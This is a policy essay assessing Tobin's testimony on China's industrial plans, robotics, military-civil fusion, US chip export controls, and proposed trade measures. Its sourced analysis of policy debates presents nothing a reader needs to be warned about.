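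*China's Phantom Deindustrialisation* (Baldwin 2026) reports that the price of Chinese manufactures fell by about 46 per cent relative to prices across China's economy between 2005 and 2025, while real output grew more than sixfold. China's share of the world's actual goods may therefore be growing even if its share measured in money is flat. Tobin's argument requires only that China's share stay very large.

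### The plans behind the factories

Tobin treats Made in China 2025 as one document in a long series. She begins with the 2006 plan for science and technology, which stressed "indigenous innovation", or technology developed at home. The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) set milestones for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China less dependent on foreign goods. SHINE lists its ten sectors, which range from robotics and aerospace to farm machinery.

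Naughton told the commission that China's policy had been less continuous than Tobin described. In 2006, he said, China had used up the easy growth that came from moving farmers into factories, and a light form of industrial policy was a natural next step. After 2016, the main motives became Xi's strategic ambitions and a belief that a technological revolution had begun. The turn to self-reliance in 2020 followed a trade war with the first Trump administration that had shocked and frightened Chinese leaders. If Naughton is right, part of what Tobin presents as a decades-long pursuit was a reaction to American pressure.

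The newest plan in Tobin's testimony is *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024), issued by China's industry ministry (MIIT) and its partners. It calls manufacturing the "main battlefield" for developing future industries and aims for China to lead the world in some of them by 2027. Tobin highlights nuclear fusion, quantum computing, biomanufacturing and brain-inspired technologies. The ministries also wanted progress on the metaverse and amusement equipment, and aimed for 100 each of key technologies, iconic products and leading companies by 2025. The broad list and round-number targets are better evidence of Beijing's ambition than of its likely success.

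Tobin adds that the party now wants to dominate the tools of production, the machines and materials that all manufacturing depends on. The party was still short of that goal in 2025. Chan told the same hearing that American firms were in many respects still at the cutting edge in manufacturing equipment.

Ten months after Tobin testified, eight Chinese agencies drew up a plan for something very similar to the industrial AI she had described. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It also encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The International Federation of Robotics' *China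 Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* likewise interprets China's new five-year plan as placing AI's main value in business and industry. Tobin was right about what Beijing wanted from AI, but that doesn't show that Chinese factories will get it, and the number of agents is weak evidence that factories make better goods.

### The robotics case

Robotics is Tobin's main evidence that such plans can work. A Chinese plan for 2016 to 2020 set a target of 150,000 industrial robots a year. Output reached 237,000 in 2020 and 363,000 in 2021, according to Shen's *China's Leap into Robotics for Industry*, which she cites. Caixin's *China's Robotics Revenue Soars as Industry Races to Crack Embodied AI* (2025) reports that China made 595,000 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. China now has 567 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more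 than double the number in 2020.

Tobin's concern is who depends on whom, so Chinese manufacturers' share of the domestic robot market is better evidence for her argument than output figures. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports that China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots a decade ago. In 2020, when the country beat its output target by more than half, Chinese manufacturers still supplied only 30 per cent of the industrial robots that Chinese factories installed, according to the trade publication Industrial Production Worldwide. Their share had reached 57 per cent by 2024.

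China is also by far the biggest user of industrial robots. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new ones in a single year, according to I-Connect007's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. Tobin says Beijing wants robots for two reasons: it wants to control global supply chains, and China's working-age population has shrunk by 14 million since 2016. A shrinking workforce would lead almost any government to want robots. As evidence that Beijing wants to control supply chains, she cites a Chinese company's 2016 takeover of Kuka, a leading German robot maker. She complains that Western countries tightened their screening of foreign investment afterwards but did little else.

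She warned in 2025 that without intervention American robotics would come to depend heavily on Chinese components. It already seems to do so. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* reports that even parts labelled "Made in USA" rely heavily on Chinese components and materials, and that a standard robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

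Her forecast is harder to judge for humanoid robots, which combine AI and manufacturing most directly. SemiAnalysis says one Chinese humanoid, the Unitree G1, has no American components. But China's humanoid industry as a whole still depends on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

The market is also young. In Yicai Global's *China's Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry 'ChatGPT Moment'*, Jiang Zheyuan, founder of the Chinese company Noetix Robotics, said he hoped to sell more than 10,000 robots in 2026. He said the industry was at an early stage of scaling up and that households did not yet widely use robots for chores such as laundry and cooking. Humanoids are expected to become commercial only towards the end of China's current five-year plan, and Industrial Production Worldwide estimates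 that widespread use of AI in ordinary industrial robots is five to ten years away. Tobin, however, told the commissioners that the technology was already here. China leads in conventional robots but has yet to show that it can turn that into a lead in robots that run on AI.

### "Beyond Fusion" and the idea of a single system

*Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024), published six months before the hearing, is Tobin's fullest account of how Beijing turns industry into military power. It examines military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian research and industry serve the military and vice versa. Hu Jintao promoted the idea in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to carry it out.

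Chinese officials began to play down the term in 2019, after American criticism. Tobin and her colleagues argue that the policy continued under another phrase, "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which Xi had used at the 2017 party congress. They trace this phrase much as Tobin had traced slogans in 2018. It is broader than the old term, describing a system that can mobilise all the resources of the state and society to increase China's power in peacetime or war. They want Washington to speak of "systems rivalry" instead of "competition", because "competition" implies that both sides accept the same rules.

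Shipbuilding is an example of China's military-civil fusion. China produced 5 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1999. By 2023 it led in both merchant ships and warships, with about 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Its newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, shares assembly facilities with commercial ships, some of them for foreign customers, so foreign orders help keep a naval yard busy. BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, began as a military project and now has commercial uses around the world. Military-civil fusion also draws in foreign technology. American officials tightened controls on chips after US semiconductor technology was found in a Chinese supercomputer designed to help develop hypersonic missiles.

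The article's evidence does not fully support its claim that military-civil fusion has been a success. BeiDou dates from the 2000s and the shipyards' rise began around 1999, long before Xi made fusion a national strategy, so both might have succeeded without it. The article also cites party commentators who praised China's response to COVID-19 as proof that the system worked. These commentators were not neutral, and the controls provoked a backlash within China.

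The price wars among Chinese firms, which Baldwin blames partly on rival local governments, are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a single system. Beijing can probably commandeer a shipyard in a crisis even if it doesn't direct them all in ordinary times. That possibility is enough to worry a foreign supplier, which can't be sure that a civilian customer will stay civilian.

### Whether the best models decide the contest

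Many people in Washington think that the most capable AI models will matter more than factories. They reason that a model able to do research and engineering could improve everything else, including factories and robots. Even a short lead in AI might then grow, and China's assembly lines would matter less. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, opened the 2025 hearing by naming human-like artificial general intelligence among the technologies that could give the first country to deploy them a significant commercial and military advantage.

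Tobin accepts part of this. In 2024 she and her colleagues named America's growing lead in AI and China's weak economy as two main obstacles to military-civil fusion. At the hearing she called the United States the leader in AI "far and away", with China close behind. She wants to protect the American lead but does not think it is enough. Emily de La Bruyère of Horizon Advisory, a consultancy, asked the commission what leading in AI means. It could mean controlling the foundation for other technologies, applying technologies that others developed, or getting there first.

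In late 2026 the strongest models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. A factory that wants to inspect welds or schedule deliveries can probably tolerate that delay, especially if the model is cheap. The America First Policy Institute's *Congressional Testimony* says that DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, undersell those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Microsoft is reportedly considering them to save money. The institute, an advocacy group, blames Chinese subsidies, but free downloads would attract cost-conscious customers anyway. A few months could matter far more in AI research, where each model may help to build the next. Beijing also seems to want more than AI for factories, since the first task in the "AI + Manufacturing" plan is to secure more compute, including advanced chips for training models.

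The strength of Tobin's view depends largely on how quickly better software leads to more physical goods. Jiang told Yicai Global that a humanoid has hundreds or even thousands of components, and that a shortage of any one can halt production. An AI model might design a better robot joint, but manufacturers still have to make it by the thousand, and China has most of the suppliers. That favours Tobin's view for the next few years. Her view would be weaker if AI soon allowed factories to run with far fewer skilled workers, because that would ease the talent shortage she told the commission was arguably America's biggest obstacle in the technology contest.

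### The dangers of AI in her work

Most of the AI dangers Tobin discusses come from what Beijing might do with the technology. She worries about dependence, arguing that if American factories modernise with components Beijing controls, they will open new routes for cyberattacks on a sector that hackers already attack more than any other. *Beyond Fusion* also describes China's plans for AI-enabled warfare and the robot dogs its military had used to shout orders at residents. It reports that surveillance outlasted the pandemic, with neighbourhood monitoring still in place in mid-2024.

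Neither that article nor her 2025 testimony discusses loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems will act against people's wishes and nobody will be able to stop them. She came closest when she proposed relieving an overstretched agency by having AI agents help export-control officials monitor trade data and flag oddities for a human to follow up.

The omission affects her argument, because losing control of AI would threaten both countries whichever one led. A government that took the danger seriously might slow some of its own AI work or seek limits with Beijing, and either would be hard to combine with a race for technological leadership. The subject was also outside the hearing's question of who was winning, though Xi touched on it in Shanghai when he called for human control of AI.

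## The US strategy Tobin recommends on chips, export controls and trade

Tobin bases her recommendations on the judgement that Beijing will not change its behaviour. By 2022 Washington had brought 27 cases against China at the WTO and won every one that reached a decision, yet the practices she calls brute force economics continued, and many got worse. She concluded that American officials should focus first on their own country's choices, then on influencing those of their allies, and expect little from talks with China.

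### From disentanglement to "promote, push back and pool"

In her 2022 essay, Tobin called this strategy selective disentanglement. The United States would gradually loosen its economic ties with China, but only where they did the most harm to security and competitiveness, such as in critical infrastructure and advanced technology. The plan had three parts: build on American strengths such as universities and finance, stop helping China accumulate technological power, and shift trade towards friendly countries. *The US Needs a Techno-Industrial Strategy*, a 2024 article she wrote with Addis Goldman, also set out a three-part strategy. In her February 2025 testimony, Tobin kept the three parts of the 2022 plan but gave them shorter names: promote American industry, push back against Chinese practices, and pool strength with allies.

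Her emphasis had changed, though. In 2022 she warned against trying to "out-China China" and put research, 5G applications and education first. By 2025 she wanted a national plan to rebuild manufacturing with government support, and she valued pushing back against China partly because it would give the US time to rebuild.

The 2022 essay argues that Americans should not give China material support that would speed up its military modernisation, help Beijing use technology for repression, or weaken American and allied high-tech industries in the long run. Tobin saw growing agreement in Washington on the first two limits. The third is much broader, because almost any sale of advanced technology helps the buyer compete. American companies would also have to give up revenue now to protect their industry later, and they may disagree about what protects it.

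Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came close to endorsing the competitiveness test in September 2022, when he said the United States needed as large a lead as possible in key technologies. Three weeks later the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Not all of his colleagues agreed. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia keep selling China a chip about as good as one Washington later banned. Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

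Biden officials defended the controls mainly as a way to slow China's military. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that this was "a nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition. If he is right, Biden officials were applying Tobin's most contested test without admitting it.

### "A speed bump, not a moat"

Tobin thinks the United States has the most to protect in chips, because AI needs ever more compute and China cannot yet make enough of the best chips. But she told the commission that export controls are "a speed bump, not a moat". They slow a rival down without keeping it out, so their value depends on how the United States uses the extra time. At the same hearing, her former colleague David Lin called them "a depreciating asset", meaning they achieve less the longer Washington waits to use them.

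DeepSeek launched a model close to the best American ones on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Although the launch made the export controls look weak, Tobin saw it as evidence in their favor because DeepSeek had used American chips. According to the transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she said that DeepSeek had smuggled some, bought some before the controls covered them, and bought others, Nvidia's H20s, legally. The dates support her account, since Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers to comply with the 2022 limits, and Washington did not ban them until October 2023. She also cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

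So DeepSeek's success is poor evidence for or against export controls, since the company had not yet felt their full effect. Tobin predicted that the effect would grow as AI needed more compute, provided Washington enforced the rules. She did not say how many of DeepSeek's chips were smuggled, which matters because better enforcement would have stopped only those.

Tobin wanted officials to update the export-control rules regularly so that companies could not keep designing chips just below the limit. She wanted more money and better tools for enforcement, and she wanted the government to work with industry on technical measures against smuggling. A whistleblower programme, modelled on the US stock-market regulator's, would bring in tips about violations. She also wanted Washington to move faster from blacklists of companies to rules covering all of China.

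Suppose Washington blacklists a hypothetical chip designer in Shenzhen, Red Lake Computing, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it advanced memory. Red Lake moves the work to a new subsidiary in Suzhou, Blue Hill, which is not on the list and can buy the same memory without a licence. American officials have to discover Blue Hill, trace its owner and add it to the list, and by then Red Lake may have registered another company. Under a country-wide rule, suppliers would need a licence to sell to Blue Hill because it is in China. If the rule also covered foreign companies with Chinese owners, they would need one to sell to an office that Red Lake opened in Malaysia.

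Washington was already using both methods when Tobin testified. In December 2024 it added 140 Chinese companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) notes that the additions left out the subsidiaries of Huawei and the memory maker CXMT that were developing high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. A new rule on the memory itself had no such gap. It covered every customer in China and every customer elsewhere that a China-based company owned, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

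Country-wide rules force Red Lake to smuggle chips it could previously have bought through a subsidiary. A Malaysian firm with no Chinese owner can still buy chips and secretly ship them on. Smuggling is riskier for Red Lake only if someone is checking for it, so this proposal depends on the enforcement money Tobin also asked for.

### Washington loosens the controls

Over the following year the Trump administration moved away from Tobin's advice. It started in May 2025 by withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers with different access to American AI chips, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting them through other countries. Tobin had praised it as a promising way for trusted partners to work together. The new administration withdrew it because many officials thought it kept American companies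 out of legitimate markets. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that selling chips more widely makes them more likely to leak to China, while tighter limits leave customers for Chinese companies to win.

The administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed itself that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Tobin told The Wire China that the United States had "handed China the key to unlock their biggest constraint in the AI race". She said China wanted to become self-reliant in advanced AI chips but had not managed it, and that the sales gave it a "bridge" until it could.

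In January 2026 the administration went further, with a rule covering Nvidia's more powerful H200. Officials would now judge each export application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Sellers must certify, among other things, that the exports won't significantly delay American orders. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could let up to a million chips reach China. According to a report described in CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), China could then buy twice as much AI computing power as it can make.

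Buying H200s would help China substantially, but Beijing has been reluctant to allow it. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that Nvidia has licences for limited quantities of the chips but expects no meaningful shipments soon, because both the US and Chinese governments restrict them. Beijing's restrictions fit Tobin's view that it puts self-reliance first, and they mean the sales have so far helped China less than she feared.

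Enforcement has had a mixed record. The administration proposed a 59 per cent increase in funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. But by September 2025 the bureau had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export-control policy and licences, according to The Wire China. The White House had also closed the NSC directorate that helped design the controls. Tobin called the NSC's role as a guide and balanced adviser "either inoperative or, at best, really starved".

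Congress has been closer to her position. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026. The Chip Security Act, which was also before Congress at the time, would require checks on where exported chips end up, much like the technical measures she proposed.

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the administration's softer line to fear of China's controls on rare earths. Tobin had warned for years that dependence on such materials would give Beijing leverage, and Beijing seems to have used that leverage against the US export controls she considers essential.

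### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Critics argue that the controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the commission that Chinese chip factories had little reason to try Chinese machines while they could buy foreign ones, so domestic toolmakers had few customers and little chance to improve. Now the factories run pilot lines specifically to develop domestic equipment.

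In 2022 Tobin argued that China's drive for self-reliance began many years before the recent tensions, tracing it to the 2006 science plan. Tim Khang, another witness at the 2025 hearing, agreed that China would have pursued it anyway. Dohmen accepted this too, but she claimed that controls had made an old ambition more urgent, which could be true however early the ambition began. Naughton partly supported Dohmen, telling the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the finely targeted controls of 2023 had surprised Chinese leaders and added to their sense of urgency. He still called export controls critical, and Dohmen rated them somewhere between useful and important. The argument is about whether China loses more from the delay than it gains from the extra effort at home.

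The delay still looks larger in the quantity of compute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far short of domestic demand, according to The Wire China. In January 2026 CNAS described an estimate that H200 sales could let China buy twice the computing power it can make, which also suggests a shortfall. Some of this shortfall would exist without the controls, because China was already behind in chipmaking when they began.

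In Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that Nvidia would face a much greater threat from Huawei if Washington had never restricted the Chinese company. His claim is plausible because a 2020 rule let Washington stop TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, from supplying Huawei.

DeepSeek has now released models that support Huawei's Ascend chips, which is some evidence for Dohmen's side. Customers can run a finished model on Chinese hardware, and Huawei gets the cooperation with a demanding domestic user that Dohmen says Chinese toolmakers used to lack. But the releases do not show that Huawei's chips can train a leading model, and Tobin had told the commission that training was where the American advantage in chips really mattered.

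China is also getting more out of old lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands has restricted exports of the most advanced kind since 2019, but China still has several hundred older ones. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, forecasts that these can almost certainly print millions of high-end chips in 2026 for Huawei to package into AI processors. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) concludes that controls have slowed China but that the older equipment is helping it narrow the gap. AEI wants to limit China's ability to buy and upgrade the older machines too. Tobin asked for regular updates of this kind, but each new limit also gives Chinese toolmakers another market without foreign competitors.

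Smuggling weakens the controls further. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes a network that bought Nvidia chips through front buyers, stripped off the labels and rebranded them under a fictional company name before sending them towards China. The Justice Department has also charged three people it accuses of ordering about 750 servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of any diversion, which is hard to reconcile with such cases. No one can tell from these cases how much of China's compute is smuggled, because officials can count only the shipments they find.

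Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, call the result the worst of both worlds because technology leaks to China while American companies have less incentive to invest. The cost to Nvidia is real but easy to overstate. China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, but its revenue from China almost tripled.

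### The presumption of subsidy

Tobin's most unusual trade proposal borrows from the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, which presumes that any goods from Xinjiang involved forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. In 2022 she wanted to extend the principle to technology leaving the United States, so that an American company would have to show that a deal with China would not harm security or competitiveness. By 2025 she also wanted Washington to presume that the Chinese state had subsidised imported products in strategic sectors, and to lower trade barriers only for companies that proved otherwise.

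An invented Chinese company, Tianlu Robotics, sells a robot arm for $20,000 to a small factory in Ohio. Tobin would apply a tariff on presumed subsidy to sectors chosen from Beijing's industrial plans, so robots would be covered. If the tariff were 50 per cent, the arm would cost the factory $30,000. At a lower rate of 5 per cent, it would cost $21,000, but to get that rate the importer would have to show that Tianlu had no state support. Tianlu's accounts might contain no grants, but the city might have leased it land cheaply, a state bank might have lent to it below the market rate, and its motor supplier might have had subsidies that Tianlu may not know about. The arm would probably stay on the higher tariff.

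Beijing reports its subsidies poorly and outsiders struggle to measure them, so it makes sense to ask for proof from the companies, which have the best access to the facts. But an honest company would find it very hard to prove that it had received no subsidies. Tobin told the commission that few Chinese companies deeply embedded in the state system were likely to meet the standard. In practice, the presumption would therefore work much like a high tariff on Chinese goods in strategic sectors. When Commissioner Carte Goodwin asked about the standard of proof and who would decide, Tobin said she had not mapped out all the details.

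The tariff might not save American robot makers either. A standard arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, so if prices are proportional to costs, Tianlu's American rival charges $44,000. The tariff would have to be 120 per cent to close that gap. It also adds $10,000 to what the Ohio factory pays for each Chinese robot, which works against Tobin's aim of getting small factories to automate. She also recommends that the Commerce Department consider restricting imports of Chinese robot parts because of the risk of cyberattacks. Those restrictions could raise the cost of American robots as well.

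### Factories, workers and investment

Tobin's model for promoting industry is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put $52 billion into American semiconductors. She told the commission that it had already attracted nearly $450 billion of private investment and that TSMC was making advanced chips in Arizona. Some of that investment might have come without the subsidy, but production in Arizona is a concrete result. She wanted the government to finish implementing the law and then fund research into computing technologies that could succeed silicon.

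For other industries, Tobin proposed tax breaks to help small and medium-sized manufacturers buy equipment and train staff. She said these firms make up 98 per cent of American manufacturers and that the tax breaks would cost far less than another CHIPS Act. Two commissioners raised the political difficulty that voters often want factories back for the jobs, which robots seem to threaten. Tobin answered that China had taken the jobs years ago and that the problem now was a lack of workers. Manufacturers had 600,000 unfilled posts, and her written testimony gave a projection of 2.1 million by 2030. She therefore wanted more automation, more training and easier immigration for skilled workers. That answers the economic worry better than the political one, since a highly automated factory may bring a town far fewer jobs than the factory it lost.

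Tobin argued in 2022 that American investment in China often brings know-how, which can help China more than the money does. American firms had joined 58 deals in China's semiconductor industry between 2017 and 2020. She called for a system to screen such investment. By 2025 she was asking Washington to update its restrictions on investment in both directions to cover fields such as biotechnology and humanoid robots, where China had not yet overtaken the United States.

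Naughton and Chan would take a different approach to industries that China already leads. Naughton told the commission that Chinese investment in American solar and battery factories would be good for the United States. Chan wanted Washington to demand technology in return for access to the American market, as Beijing has long done for access to China's, though he acknowledged that Beijing was already trying to keep core technology in China.

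### Trade among democracies

In 2022 Tobin proposed that small groups of countries keep Chinese companies out of particular industries unless the companies met strict conditions. By 2025 she wanted a full two-track trade system, inspired by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO. She summed it up as "free trade for free people, managed trade for autocracies". Democracies produce more than 60 per cent of world GDP, so together they could outweigh China's threats to close its market.

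It is not clear which countries would qualify. In her slogan, Tobin sorts countries by how they are governed, but in her testimony she also proposes preferential treatment for partners with a record of keeping their commitments. Vietnam, an authoritarian state to which many companies have moved production to reduce their dependence on China, could easily qualify under one standard and not the other.

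The larger difficulty is getting democracies to act together while the United States puts tariffs on them. *Australia's economic security outlook* reports that participants in an Australian workshop understood why Washington had changed course on trade, but thought uncertainty over its tariffs made economic coordination with allies difficult and unlikely. One workshop is a small sample, but the uncertainty is clear. CEPA's *US Chips and China* describes a 25 per cent US tariff on some advanced chips, imposed weeks after Washington eased restrictions on chip sales to China, and a Supreme Court ruling that limits the president's power to impose certain tariffs.

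Washington has sometimes won cooperation through pressure. The Netherlands and Japan were reluctant to restrict their chipmaking equipment companies, but they agreed to do so in January 2023, three months after the United States acted alone. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with the United States.

Pressure may be enough to get a narrow agreement on a few machines, but a trade bloc has to offer its members reliable access to the American market in return for the Chinese business they give up. Tariffs on those members make that offer less believable. In her written testimony, Tobin calls tariffs just one tool among several but does not address American tariffs on allies.
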